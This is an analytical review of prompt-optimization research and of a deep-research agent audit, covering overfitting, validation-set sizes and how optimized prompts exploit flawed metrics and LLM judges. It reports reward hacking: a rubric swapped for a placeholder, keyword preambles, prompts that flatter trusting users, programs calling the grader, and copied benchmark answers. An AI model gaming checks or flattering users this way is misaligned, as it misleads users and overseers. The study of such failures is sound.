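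Agrawal and colleagues also used more than a few dozen examples on most tasks, typically 150 for training and 300 for selection. The exception was AIME, with 45 competition problems for each. GEPA still improved the AIME test score with both models, although the test set is very small.

### OPRO's check for overfitting

The evidence for running OPRO without a validation set comes from two experiments from 2023. Yang and colleagues divided the examples equally into training, validation and test sets and measured validation accuracy every three steps. One task, judging whether sentences about sports are plausible, had at most 83 examples in each set.

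Training and validation accuracy rose and fell together, but this is limited evidence against overfitting. The curves average three searches, which smooths out the luck of any single one. They show that later instructions tended to be better, but not whether the top-scoring instruction from one search is the best, which is what a user who runs a single search needs to know. The check also used more training examples than the main experiments on BIG-Bench Hard, which had only about 50 per task and where training accuracy was often well above test accuracy.

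Some gaps between training and test accuracy were smaller. With about 260 training problems from GSM8K, the instruction "Let's do the math!" scored 78.2% on the training set and 76.3% on the test set. OPRO's instructions were usually a sentence or two, so they had little room for narrow rules. But some grew longer. In a task about humorous misspellings of film and artist names, the instruction grew from a short phrase to one with three worked examples by step 38, including "Schindler's Lost". Yang and colleagues suggest using more training examples and stopping the search earlier to reduce overfitting.

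### Does any number of examples suffice?

DSPy's documentation recommends its simplest demonstration method for about 10 examples and random search over demonstrations for 50 or more. According to another page, 30 examples can provide substantial value, but users should aim for at least 300, with 20% for training and 80% for validation. With that split, 30 examples would leave six for training. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* used 24 examples for training and 24 for validation, and cites a range of 20 to 100 for GEPA. These figures are practical advice, and few experiments have tested them by changing only the number of examples.

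*Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* (2025) scored candidate prompts on 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 examples. With GPT-3.5, the final prompts improved up to 20 examples, then stayed level or got slightly worse. The paper suggests that 20 may be the best balance of cost and quality. But it compared methods for picking informative examples, so 20 examples chosen at random might do less well. It also didn't test much larger sets, such as 200 examples.

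*DLPO* (2025) compared prompts tuned on 50 and 100 training examples from GSM8K. It tested them on GSM8K, two other sets of mathematics problems (BGSM and MATH), and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The batch size is the number of examples the optimizer reads at each step. The figures are means and standard deviations.

| Training examples | Batch size | GSM8K | BGSM | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
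| 50 | 3 | 93.3 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 1.2 | 79.7 ± 12.7 | 73.9 ± 3.1 |
| 50 | 6 | 93.2 ± 2.3 | 52.7 ± 4.2 | 85.0 ± 13.9 | 65.6 ± 5.7 |
| 100 | 6 | 94.3 ± 0.5 | 57.0 ± 0.8 | 90.3 ± 0.6 | 69.7 ± 3.7 |

At the same batch size, doubling the examples raised all four averages and made the results more consistent, especially on BBH. On BGSM and MATH, however, reducing the batch size from 6 to 3 with 50 examples helped more than doubling the data. A threshold measured with one batch size might not hold for another.

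The number of examples needed also depends on the optimizer. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a larger validation set improved the prompts MIPROv2 produced but hardly helped GEPA.

The number of examples needed also depends on the goal. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) searched for prompts that help GPT-2 and Gemma-3 predict whether reviews are positive or negative. A 50% chance of finding the best prompt required 1,000 to 2,000 examples, while studies typically use 200. A user who only wants to improve on the seed prompt needs far fewer, because the difference between a bad prompt and a good one is much larger than the difference between the two best.

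These results don't support a general threshold for the number of examples. GEPA lost 28 points with 30 training examples in *MAGE* and gained on AIME with 45, but the tasks, models and implementations all differed. Even a perfect optimizer would need more examples for some tasks than for others, because it can't learn a rule that its examples don't cover. If a convention applies to 3% of the department's clauses, a random sample of 30 has a 40% chance ($0.97^{30}$) of containing none of them. With 100 clauses, the chance falls to about 5%.

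## How optimized prompts exploit errors in the metric

More examples reduce overfitting, but they don't help when the metric gives credit for the wrong thing. The optimizer keeps the highest-scoring prompts, including some that score highest because of this error, so it can exploit the error without detecting it.

### The proxy gap

The proxy gap of a prompt, $g(p) = M(p) - Q(p)$, is its expected metric score minus its expected true quality. As Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the subtraction only makes sense if both quantities are on the same scale. The legal department can subtract the lawyer's pass rate from the judge's pass rate, but not from an average rating out of 5. The seed prompt usually has a gap too, so the warning sign is a gap that grows during the search.

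An error in the metric that barely affects the seed prompt's score can greatly inflate the score of a prompt found by search. Suppose the contract program labels 30% of clauses wrongly. The judge passes two-thirds of the wrong labels if the reason begins "Under the operative language of this clause", and none of them otherwise. With the seed prompt, one reason in a hundred begins this way, so the error adds $0.01 \times 0.30 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.002$ to the pass rate, or 0.2 points. If a new instruction requires the phrase in every reason, the error adds 20 points, even though the judge hasn't changed.

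A larger validation set doesn't solve this, because the earlier winner's curse formula also applies to the metric's own errors. If $e$ is the standard deviation of those errors across candidates, instead of the sampling error, the real share of the winner's lead is still $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. When true quality and the metric's errors vary equally between prompts, only half the lead is real, no matter how many clauses the department scores.

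### Errors that can't mislead the search

Some errors give a search nothing to exploit, such as Wahi's example of a metric that is wrong by a constant. Every prompt then has the same proxy gap, so the ranking stays correct. But if the optimizer accepts demonstrations that score above a fixed threshold, adding a positive constant lets worse ones through. A metric can also rank individual outputs correctly but rank prompts incorrectly. Suppose a metric reports the square of true quality. A prompt whose outputs all have a quality of 0.5 averages 0.25. A prompt whose outputs are half 0 and half 0.9 averages about 0.41, so it wins even though its true average is only 0.45.

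### How more searching turns harmful

Wahi also analyzes a small numerical model with five kinds of output. The metric scores the three common kinds almost correctly but gives high scores to the other two, which are rare and poor.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
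| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The simplest search draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest metric score. These averages follow from the probabilities above:

| Outputs drawn | Metric score | True quality | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | −0.008 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 | 0.659 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 | 0.897 |

With one draw, the metric is almost exactly right on average, so a check of the seed prompt would find nothing wrong. Choosing the best of eight draws more than doubles true quality. With 100 draws, true quality is lower than with no search, but the metric score is still rising. The draws in this model are outputs, but a search over prompts can fail in the same way if a few rare candidates score higher than their quality justifies.

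Wahi used a simple mathematical model of prompt optimization that could change the output probabilities only in one fixed way and by a limited amount. With the metric above, this limit helped, and true quality ended at 0.603. With a second metric, which gave the worthless but common output a score of 0.90, true quality fell to 0.042. Limiting how far a prompt can change the model's behavior is therefore not enough when the metric overrates an output the model already produces often.

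A smaller change can be worse than a larger one. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, but the metric gives the second a score of 1. One policy moves most of the probability to the first output, and another raises the second output's probability from 0.33 to 0.40. The first policy is about 20 times as far from the original by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.280 against 0.013), but its proxy gap falls to 0.15, while the other policy's gap rises to 0.40. A one-line edit to a prompt therefore needs as much checking as a full rewrite.

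These examples illustrate Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results suggesting that the effect of strong optimization depends mainly on whether exceptionally good outcomes are more common than exceptionally large errors in the metric. Optimization stays useful if they are, and can become harmful if the large errors are more common. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, so they don't predict what will happen with a given judge.

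### A placeholder that beat the rubric

Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running optimizers on contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. One early prototype tuned the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, using the judge's mean error against reference ratings as the metric.

The model that wrote the revisions replaced the whole scoring rubric with the placeholder "[...Core Rubrics...]". Without a rubric, the judge returned prose that lacked the expected rating fields. The scoring script couldn't parse this output, so it recorded a 3 on every dimension and reported no error. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer selected the prompt with the placeholder.

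A judge that always answers 3 can have a lower mean error than a real judge because 3 is the middle of the scale and so never far from any rating. If reviewers rate three pieces of code 2, 3 and 4 and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4 and 5, the lenient judge's mean error is 1.33. A constant 3 has a mean error of 0.67, although it can't distinguish good code from bad. The placeholder prompt would not have scored well on rank correlation, because a judge that rates everything the same produces no ranking.

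The original judge was also poor. Its ratings were slightly less accurate than a constant 3, so a team that fixed the script and went back to the old prompt would still have had a poor judge. Scoring a constant rating before the search would have revealed this.

According to the text, only a human audit caught the problem, but a table in the paper includes the same incident among the automatic rejections.

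### Writing in the judge's vocabulary

In the second incident, a judge compared the program's explanation of a contract defect with a human reviewer's, and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. This edit raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, as mentioned earlier, with no gain in precision.

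Wahi says that nothing in the edit history pointed the optimizer toward these keywords. But the model that diagnosed failures read the failed cases together with the judge's verdicts, which may have been enough of a hint.

The pass rate rose by 56.9 points, but the proxy gap may have grown by less. This kind of judge had also rejected sensible explanations because they lacked a standard phrase. If some of the original failures were mistakes of this sort, part of the rise came from the new vocabulary correcting them. Precision can't show how much the gap grew, because it measures only whether the program flagged the right defects. Human grades of the explanations from before and after the change would show this, but the paper doesn't report any.

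No single test suite listed in the paper could produce both percentages, either. The largest has 100 cases, and at that size or below, only a suite of 65 could give both 23.1% and 80.0%. None of the suites has 65 cases. The number of graded explanations may have changed between the two measurements, for example from 13 to 15. The increase is still large, but it could be based on very few cases.

### A wrong label that removed correct rules

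The third incident is the import error described earlier, which led the optimizer to delete correct tax rules. The judge correctly compared the program's answer with the label, but the label was wrong, so the optimizer treated a correct answer as an error to fix. The new prompt agreed better with the labels but was worse at reviewing contracts.

One wrong label can do this if few other examples test the same rule. Suppose $k$ training cases depend on a rule and $j$ of them have flipped labels. If deleting the rule reverses the program's answer on all $k$, the program gains $j$ cases and loses $k-j$, a net change of $2j-k$. The paper's acceptance rule keeps any edit that doesn't lower the training pass rate, so the deletion survives if at least half of the $k$ labels are flipped. If only one case tests the rule, one wrong label is enough. Most of the suites in the paper had fewer than 20 cases,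 so many rules probably had only a few cases testing them.

This helps explain why a few wrong labels can be harmless in one dataset and damaging in another. In the experiment described earlier, mislabeling 10% of the examples available to a classification prompt lowered its accuracy by only 1.8 points, because the errors were spread out. An import script makes the same mistake on every record of a certain kind, so its errors may all support the same rule. The deletion would also raise the score on a test set labeled by the same script.

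### How much the incidents show

The three incidents show that a prompt optimizer can exploit a scoring defect and leave the system worse or no better than before, but they don't show how often this happens. Wahi is the sole author of both papers, and the second adds no experiments with language models. All the models in the field report came from one family, and each pass rate came from a single run. The suites had 9 to 100 cases. The systems are internal, so nobody else can rerun them.

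Wahi also recorded the incidents while running production systems, not in a controlled comparison of optimizers. In one run with the 100-case suite, which Wahi describes as the ordinary case, the training pass rate rose by 11.1 points and the held-out pass rate by 10.5, with no sign of any of these problems.

The field report also covers exploitation by the task agents themselves, which achieved perfect scores when they could read stored answers.

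### Scoring the same prompts with another judge

Optimizing prompts with one judge and scoring them with another is a more controlled way to look for exploitation. If the gain comes from the first judge's quirks, it should shrink under the second. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* did this with four task models on 2,541 questions from Swiss law exams. The optimizer was ProTeGi, which has a language model criticize failures and then edit the prompt. The table gives gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

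| Task model | Tuned with lenient judge, scored by the same | Tuned with lenient judge, scored by strict | Tuned with strict judge, scored by the same | Tuned with strict judge, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

All the gains carried over at least in part to the other judge. Prompts tuned with the strict judge improved by an average of 4.2 points under that judge and 3.1 under the lenient one. Prompts tuned with the lenient judge improved more under the strict judge (6.7 points) than under the lenient one (5.7). Quirks of a single judge therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

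Quirks that both judges share could still explain some of the improvement. The researchers read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible. But all ten were also longer than the original answers, and many LLM judges favor longer answers. The ten largest gains are also a poor sample for estimating the average improvement.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* reports a similar check on its own optimizer. The optimizer's prompts scored 0.18 points higher than a competitor's on a five-point scale, and they still scored higher when judges from other model families rescored the same outputs. This makes it less likely that the lead came from bias in the original judge, but the check compares two sets of optimized prompts and doesn't show how either set changed true quality.

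Switching to a judge that doesn't share the weakness can quickly expose a trick. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model that learned, through changes to its weights, to format answers with headings, bullets and bold text. A GPT-4o judge marked many of its wrong answers as correct. Only 6.7% of the answers the judge accepted contained the reference answer. The team switched to a simpler judge for training and never saw the behavior again.

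### Deliberately exploitable rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model's weights to increase a reward, usually call metric exploitation "reward hacking". Pan, Jones and colleagues showed in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) that a model can pursue an objective in harmful ways without any change to its weights. Biddulph and Carroll ran the most direct experiment on prompt optimizers in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, where they gave GEPA three rewards with known flaws.

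The first task used multiple-choice questions, half of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favored the hinted answer when a question had a hint and the correct answer otherwise.

In the second task, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations showed that some users trusted AI advice uncritically and others checked it. The reward favored agreeing with the trusting users, so a model could score well by identifying them and confirming their mistaken beliefs.

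In the third, the model built chains of words linked by common phrases, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", and then criticized its own work. An LLM grader read the criticism and could reject a link if the model admitted a flaw. The reward therefore encouraged the model to insist that its answer was right.

GEPA found prompts that exploited all three rewards. Most prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the strategy in plain English. Biddulph and Carroll also trained models with RL and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the strategy. At similar rates of exploitation, the reasoning mentioned it less consistently than the prompts did.

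One prompt for the second task told the model to adopt a style that "pivots entirely based on the user's history of trust or skepticism". The model was told to call the suspicion a delusion or an error if the user was skeptical, and to confirm it and cite hidden knowledge or advanced technology if the user was trusting.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model remove the passages that described exploitation. This generally reduced exploitation and improved true performance, because the remaining text contained legitimate advice about the task. These results are good evidence that the removed passages had caused at least part of the exploitation.

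The comparison with RL has some limits. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks that a model can exploit without reasoning about the exploit in writing, and they expected written reasoning to reveal the least in such tasks. RL also reached a higher reward than any prompt in two of the three tasks, so some of its strategies may have been hard to put into words. Finally, the researchers knew what exploit to look for in each task, but a legal department reading its own prompt would not.

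### What a reader can find in the prompt

In other kinds of search that produce text, people can often spot exploits by reading the output. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a user of AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for computer programs, who reported a program that had redefined the length of a list. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) found that some programs for a cloud scheduling task searched the running software for the evaluation function and used it to test their own answers. The researchers discovered this by reading the code. The scores were also suspicious, since genuine solutions reached about 0.01 and the exploits usually exceeded 0.015.

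A prompt is harder to assess than a program because its text doesn't fully determine what the model will do. In a few of Biddulph and Carroll's runs, leftover phrases still caused some exploitation after the main description of an exploit was gone. An instruction to sound confident about a word chain could look like ordinary style advice to someone who didn't know that the grader penalized admissions of error.

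If the model already uses an exploit, the optimizer may not need to add an instruction for it, so the final prompt won't necessarily reveal it. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism even with the seed prompt, so Biddulph and Carroll had to reword the task to demand criticism more forcefully before they could study the exploit.

Wahi's incidents differ in how easily someone reading the prompt would notice them. Anyone would notice a placeholder where the rubric should be. A preamble of legal terms is also visible, but it looks like a house style unless the reader knows how the judge responds to it. Nothing in the final prompt shows that the tax rules are missing, so a reader would have to compare it with an earlier version.

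### Whether the search method matters

None of these studies shows that coordinate ascent, Bayesian search or reflection is more prone to metric exploitation than the others. Biddulph and Carroll tested only one prompt optimizer, GEPA, and the legal exam study used only ProTeGi. Wahi explicitly rejects a universal ranking even of prompt optimization, weight training and selection among outputs.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of search methods. The researchers built 72 simulated systems of rules with known loopholes and measured the share of loopholes each method found with the same number of rollouts. The ranking changed with the setting. In systems based on real regulations, RL found the most (61%), followed by sampling many strategies (54%) and the evolutionary optimizer EvoPrompt (53%). In systems with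 planted loopholes, EvoPrompt found 52.4% and RL found 52.0%. When the researchers rewrote those systems as fictional worlds, sampling many strategies did best, at 61%. The searches produced individual strategies, not prompts for reuse on new inputs.

Prompt optimizers probably differ in how they come to exploit a flawed metric. If GEPA's reflection model reads a judge's comments, it may learn about the judge's preferences directly, whereas COPRO has to propose a suitable phrase by chance before the score can favor it. MIPROv2 could also introduce an exploit through its demonstrations, which it takes from successful runs. If the judge passes answers with a certain phrase, those runs will contain it, and the task model may copy it even though no instruction mentions it. That exploit could be harder to spot than one GEPA writes into an instruction. Testing these predictions would require running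 the optimizers on the same flawed metric with equal budgets and having people grade the outputs.

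## A worked audit of an optimized research agent

A validation gain can mislead because the selected prompt scored well by chance, contains copied answers, or exploits the metric. In October 2026, Elias Lumer and three colleagues tried to distinguish these causes for one agent in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They report enough detail for a reader to recheck much of their reasoning, and some of their conclusions are better supported than others.

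### The agent and its reward

A deep-research agent searches for sources on a question and writes a report with citations. The cited sources often don't support the report's claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its sources were relevant, but only 47.7% supported the accompanying claim.

The agent in the October study has two system prompts, one for an orchestrator and one for a researcher, and it searches a fixed collection of news articles. GEPA tuned both prompts to raise this reward:

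$$R = A\,(0.25L + 0.30V + 0.30F + 0.15N)$$

$A$ is the answer gate, which is 1 if the report contains the stored answer and 0 otherwise. $L$ is the share of citations that link to a page in the collection, $V$ the share whose page is relevant, and $F$ the share whose page supports the claim. $N$ scores the numbering of the citations. LLM judges determine $V$ and $F$, and code calculates $L$ and $N$.

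The gate uses a judge, GPT-5-mini, only for borderline cases. A program first looks for the stored answer in the report, after standardizing numbers and punctuation. If it finds no match, it counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the report. A report with all of them passes, one with fewer than half fails, and the judge decides the rest.

Suppose a report gives the right answer and has ten correctly numbered citations. Nine links work, eight pages are relevant and five support the claims that cite them. The reward is $0.225 + 0.24 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.765$. Without the right answer it would be 0, so changing one answer can affect the reward more than improving many citations.

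An agent may also be able to raise $F$ by splitting sentences, without finding better evidence. If a sentence makes two claims and its source supports only one, the judge should fail the citation. If the agent splits the sentence in two and cites the same source for both, one citation passes and one fails, so $F$ for that passage rises from 0 to 0.5. One of the rules GEPA found was to attach one claim to each citation. This may well help readers, who can see which claim has support, but part of the measured gain could come from the change in counting.

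### The split and the test results

Lumer and colleagues used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for the test. No news topic appeared in more than one set, and the test tasks covered 254 topics. The search had a budget of 240 rollouts. In the main run it accepted six rewrites and selected the fourth candidate. Scoring the seed prompts and all six rewrites on the validation set would have taken $7 \times 24 = 168$ of those rollouts.

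The team then repeated the search with two other random seeds and scored each winner on the same 500 test tasks.

| Run | Validation gain | Test gain | 95% interval for the test gain | Validation gain minus test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.051 to 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Second run | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.104 to 0.156 | 0.160 |
| Third run | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.086 to 0.140 | 0.034 |

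The test gains are solid evidence that the search improved the agent's reward on new topics. In the main run, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with 287 tasks improving, 147 getting worse and 66 staying the same. But the validation score overstated this gain by a factor of about 2.6. The third run also had the smallest validation gain, yet its prompts did better on the test than the main run's.

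Much of the improvement came from rules that apply to any topic. The agent had to put the answer first, make one claim per citation, check that the main content of a page supported the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. On 200 of the test tasks, the share of citations with a working link rose from 82.7% to 91.3%, and the share with a relevant source rose from 80.4% to 89.8%. The share with factual support rose from 52.7% to 62.2%, so more than a third of the citations still failed the factual check.

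The answer-first rule made the agent more likely to commit to a specific answer, and some of those answers were wrong where the seed prompts had led it to hedge. On the 200 tasks, 12 reports gained the right answer and 6 lost it. Losing the right answer could reduce a task's reward from almost 0.9 to 0.

### The copied answers

GEPA also added sections called "Known Benchmark Facts" and "Known Prior Research Hints", which list training questions with their answers and source addresses. These sections make up 52% of the words in the winning orchestrator prompt and 39% of those in the researcher prompt. GEPA began copying this material in the first accepted rewrite. Several entries don't match the stored answers.

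Across the candidates, validation reward and the share of copied text had a correlation of 0.83. This doesn't establish that the copied answers raised the score, because the general rules accumulated over the same rewrites. The correlation would appear even if only the rules helped.

The split is a stronger argument that the copied answers could not have produced the validation gain of 0.202. GEPA's reflection model reads only training examples, and here the validation set shared no topics with them. Knowing the date of one central bank's policy does not help answer a question on another topic.

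Lumer and colleagues also scored the seed and winning prompts on the 24 training questions, where the gain was only 0.090. They argue that if memorization had driven the validation gain, the training gain would have been close to 0.202. The comparison is odd, because copied training answers would inflate the training score rather than the validation score. The experiment is more useful as a test of whether the copied answers raise the score on the training questions, where they should help most.

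It is a weak test, however. The main test results imply that the change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 from task to task. With that figure, the 95% interval for an average over 24 tasks is

$$0.090 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.32}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.090 \pm 0.13$$

or roughly −0.04 to 0.22. This range includes the test gain of 0.079, the validation gain of 0.202 and no gain at all.

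Only 12 of the 24 questions came from topic families whose answers GEPA had copied. Those 12 gained 0.089 and the other 12 gained 0.090, as expected if the copied answers did nothing, but the margin of error on the difference is about 0.26. The agent already answered 22 of the 24 questions correctly with the seed prompts, so copied answers could get at most two more reports past the gate. The number of correct answers stayed at 22, so the copied answers brought no net benefit at the gate, but they might have mattered more on harder questions.

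The paper also suggests that the copied text did slight harm. On 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for families with copied answers and 0.154 for the others. The difference of 0.083 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so it could easily be due to chance.

Copied lessons may matter more when the optimizer is evaluated on the same tasks it used for tuning. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to tune the prompt of an agent that works in a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, with lessons about individual tasks. The pass rate on the 12 tasks used for tuning rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. After the team added ten new tasks, the optimized agent passed 54.5% of runs across all 22, and the original agent passed 56.8%. This looks like overfitting, but each task ran only twice, so the gain was 2 runs out of 24 and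 the later deficit was 1 run out of 44. Wang and colleagues were also promoting a rival optimizer.

### Where the extra validation gain came from

If copied answers didn't inflate the validation score, luck is the obvious alternative explanation. An average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, and GEPA returned the best of several candidates, which favors lucky scores. The difference between validation and test gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.065, about what the small validation set would produce by itself.

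The paper adds that a measure of memorization shouldn't vary so much between runs. This argument is less convincing, because each run produced different prompts, which could contain different amounts of copied text.

The components of the reward give a more specific explanation. On the validation set, the number of reports with the right answer rose from 21 to all 24. On the 200 test tasks, the share rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%. Multiplying out the average components gives a rough split of the gain:

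| Source of the gain | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| More right answers | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Better citations | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Better citations contributed almost as much on the test set as on the validation set, so most of the excess came from a net change of three answers. This is why the paper warns that 24 tasks are too few for a reliable breakdown.

Lumer and colleagues blame both the small sample and a noisy judge for the excess validation gain, but there is little evidence that the judge contributed. The component scores come from a second evaluation of the same prompts on the same tasks, and they still imply a validation gain of about 0.18. If the judge's randomness had produced the excess, most of it should have disappeared in the second evaluation. The particular 24 tasks seem a more likely cause.

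Hu and Tang's experiments support this reading. They ran GEPA with 16 validation examples on two classification tasks, using a metric that only compared outputs with stored labels, and it still overstated its gains by roughly 20 points. A gap as large as the research agent's can therefore arise without a noisy LLM judge.

### Itemized feedback and a single score

During the main search, the reflection model received separate feedback on links, relevance and factual support. To test whether this detail mattered, Lumer and colleagues ran the search with four versions of the verifier, the combination of checks and judges that produces the reward. The versions differed in how finely they scored, whether they scored each report once or three times, and whether they returned itemized feedback or only a total. The researchers ran the search twice with each version and used the same verifier to score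 all the winning prompts on 120 test tasks.

| Verifier | Validation gain | Test gain | "Gaming gap" | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine scores, itemized feedback | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Coarse scores, itemized feedback | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| Fine scores, three times, itemized feedback | 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Fine scores, total only | 0.040 | −0.021 | 0.061 | 0.030 |

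The gains carried over to the test when feedback was itemized, but the average test gain was negative when feedback was only a total. The paper calls itemized feedback "the causal ingredient", which is plausible, because a reward of 0.6 could result from broken links, irrelevant sources or unsupported claims.

The numbers are less conclusive than that phrase suggests. One of the two runs with only a total accepted no rewrite and returned the seed prompts. If its gain counts as 0, the average of −0.021 means the other run lost 0.042. On 120 tasks, the margin of error for that loss is nearly 0.06, so that run's prompts may have been no worse than the seed.

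The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is somewhat stronger. The averages differ by 0.096, a little under three standard errors, but with only two runs on each side, a conventional t-test would require a difference of more than four standard errors. Itemized feedback probably helps this agent, but the experiment doesn't establish that a single score makes the agent worse.

Scoring each report three times didn't raise the test gain, though it tripled the number of judge calls. It didn't reduce the difference between validation and test gains either (0.049 against 0.043), which is another reason to doubt that judge noise was the main cause of the overstatement. Two runs per version are too few to rule out a modest effect.

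### What the gaming gap measures

The paper defines the gaming gap as the validation gain under a search's own verifier minus the test gain under the common verifier. It reports larger gaps for the coarse verifier and for the total-only version, and concludes that weak verification leads to more gaming.

The definition combines two different things. Write $G_{\text{own}}$ for a gain over the seed prompts under the search's own verifier and $G_{\text{common}}$ for a gain under the common one. The gap is then

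$$\left[G_{\text{own}}^{\text{val}} - G_{\text{own}}^{\text{test}}\right] + \left[G_{\text{own}}^{\text{test}} - G_{\text{common}}^{\text{test}}\right]$$

The first bracket compares two sets of tasks under one verifier, so it measures overfitting and chance in selection. Metric exploitation would appear in the second bracket, which compares two verifiers on the same tasks. The paper reports only the sum of the two. Also scoring the test reports with each search's own verifier would have separated them.

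The second bracket would also miss any exploit that works on both verifiers. If splitting sentences raises $F$ without improving the evidence, it raises $F$ under any verifier that counts citations the same way, so the effect cancels out. Only a comparison with human judgments of the whole report could reveal it.

The four versions also differ little from each other. Their gaming gaps range from 0.043 to 0.071, while the corresponding gaps in the three main runs ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 with the same setup. The total-only figure of 0.061 is the average of one run that changed nothing and one with a gap of about 0.12, almost exactly the gap of the main run with itemized feedback. A large gaming gap is a good reason to distrust a validation score, but we can't tell from these four values which verifier is easiest to exploit.

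### The prompts without the copied answers

Lumer and colleagues also removed the copied sections from the winning prompts, together with two citation examples that contained answers, and kept the general rules. They scored the stripped prompts, the full prompts and the seed on 100 test tasks.

| Comparison | Difference in reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped prompts minus seed | 0.047 | −0.011 to 0.106 |
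| Full prompts minus stripped prompts | 0.036 | −0.021 to 0.096 |
| Full prompts minus seed | 0.083 | 0.019 to 0.148 |

The stripped prompts recovered 0.047 of the 0.083 gain, or about 57%. The paper concludes that the rules account for most of the improvement and that the copied answers have no effect. Both could be true, but the intervals are also compatible with the stripped prompts being no better than the seed, or as good as the full prompts.

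Even if the remaining 0.036 is real, it may not come from the copied answers. The two deleted examples also showed the agent what a good citation looks like, which may have helped. A version that kept their format but replaced the facts with invented ones would have tested this.

The interval for the difference between the full and stripped prompts extends about 0.06 on either side. Scoring the stripped prompts on all 500 test tasks would have narrowed that to about 0.026, enough to distinguish a difference of 0.036 from zero. This would have taken only 400 more rollouts, because the team had already scored the seed and full prompts on all 500 tasks.

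The team made the stripped version by deleting text from GEPA's output, although the paper describes it as a hand-written recipe and suggests that a practitioner could write such rules without a search. A test of what a person could achieve alone would need rules written by someone who had not seen the optimized prompts.

There are still practical reasons to strip the prompts. The optimized agent used about 193,000 tokens per query, versus the original's 146,000, though this comparison covers only six queries per version. The paper attributes the increase to the agent reading more source material. The longer prompts probably contributed too, since an agent normally resends its system prompt with every model call. Answers in the prompts could also mislead the agent once the facts change.

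### Human labels and a judge from another company

The agent, the reflection model and the judges were all built on OpenAI models, so the judges might have favored the style of related models. To check the judges, one researcher labeled 48 sampled citations without seeing the verdicts. The published comparison covers 45 decisions on relevance and 45 on factual support. The team also had Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, judge the same citations.

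| Judge | Criterion | Agreement with the human | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relevance | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| OpenAI | Factual support | 80.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Relevance | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Factual support | 80.0% | 0.61 |

The OpenAI judges were too strict in all ten disagreements about relevance. In seven of the nine disagreements about factual support, they were too lenient, accepting pages on the right topic that didn't support the specific claim. This leniency is the greater concern because factual support has a weight of 0.30 and was the weakest part of the agent's reports.

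*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendencies in a larger benchmark, which compared eight judges with human-reviewed labels on 624 citations, many containing deliberate errors. GPT-5-mini, the relevance judge in the agent study, was stricter than the labels, while GPT-5.4-mini, the factual judge, was more lenient. Its published scores imply that it passed about 26% of the claims, compared with 18% for the labels. The benchmark used a single, deliberately difficult report, so these rates may not apply to ordinary ones.

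A lenient judge inflates the gain only if the optimized prompts lead to more citations of the kind it wrongly accepts. The 48 labels can't show whether this happened, because the paper doesn't compare the judge's errors on the two sets of reports.

Lumer and colleagues examined that question by having Claude Opus 4.8 score 12 test tasks. The gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the OpenAI judges. This is mildly reassuring, since a gain that depended on biases of the OpenAI judges should have been smaller under Claude. With only 12 tasks, though, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.18. A much better test would be to have people label a few hundred citations from each version of the agent without knowing which version wrote them.

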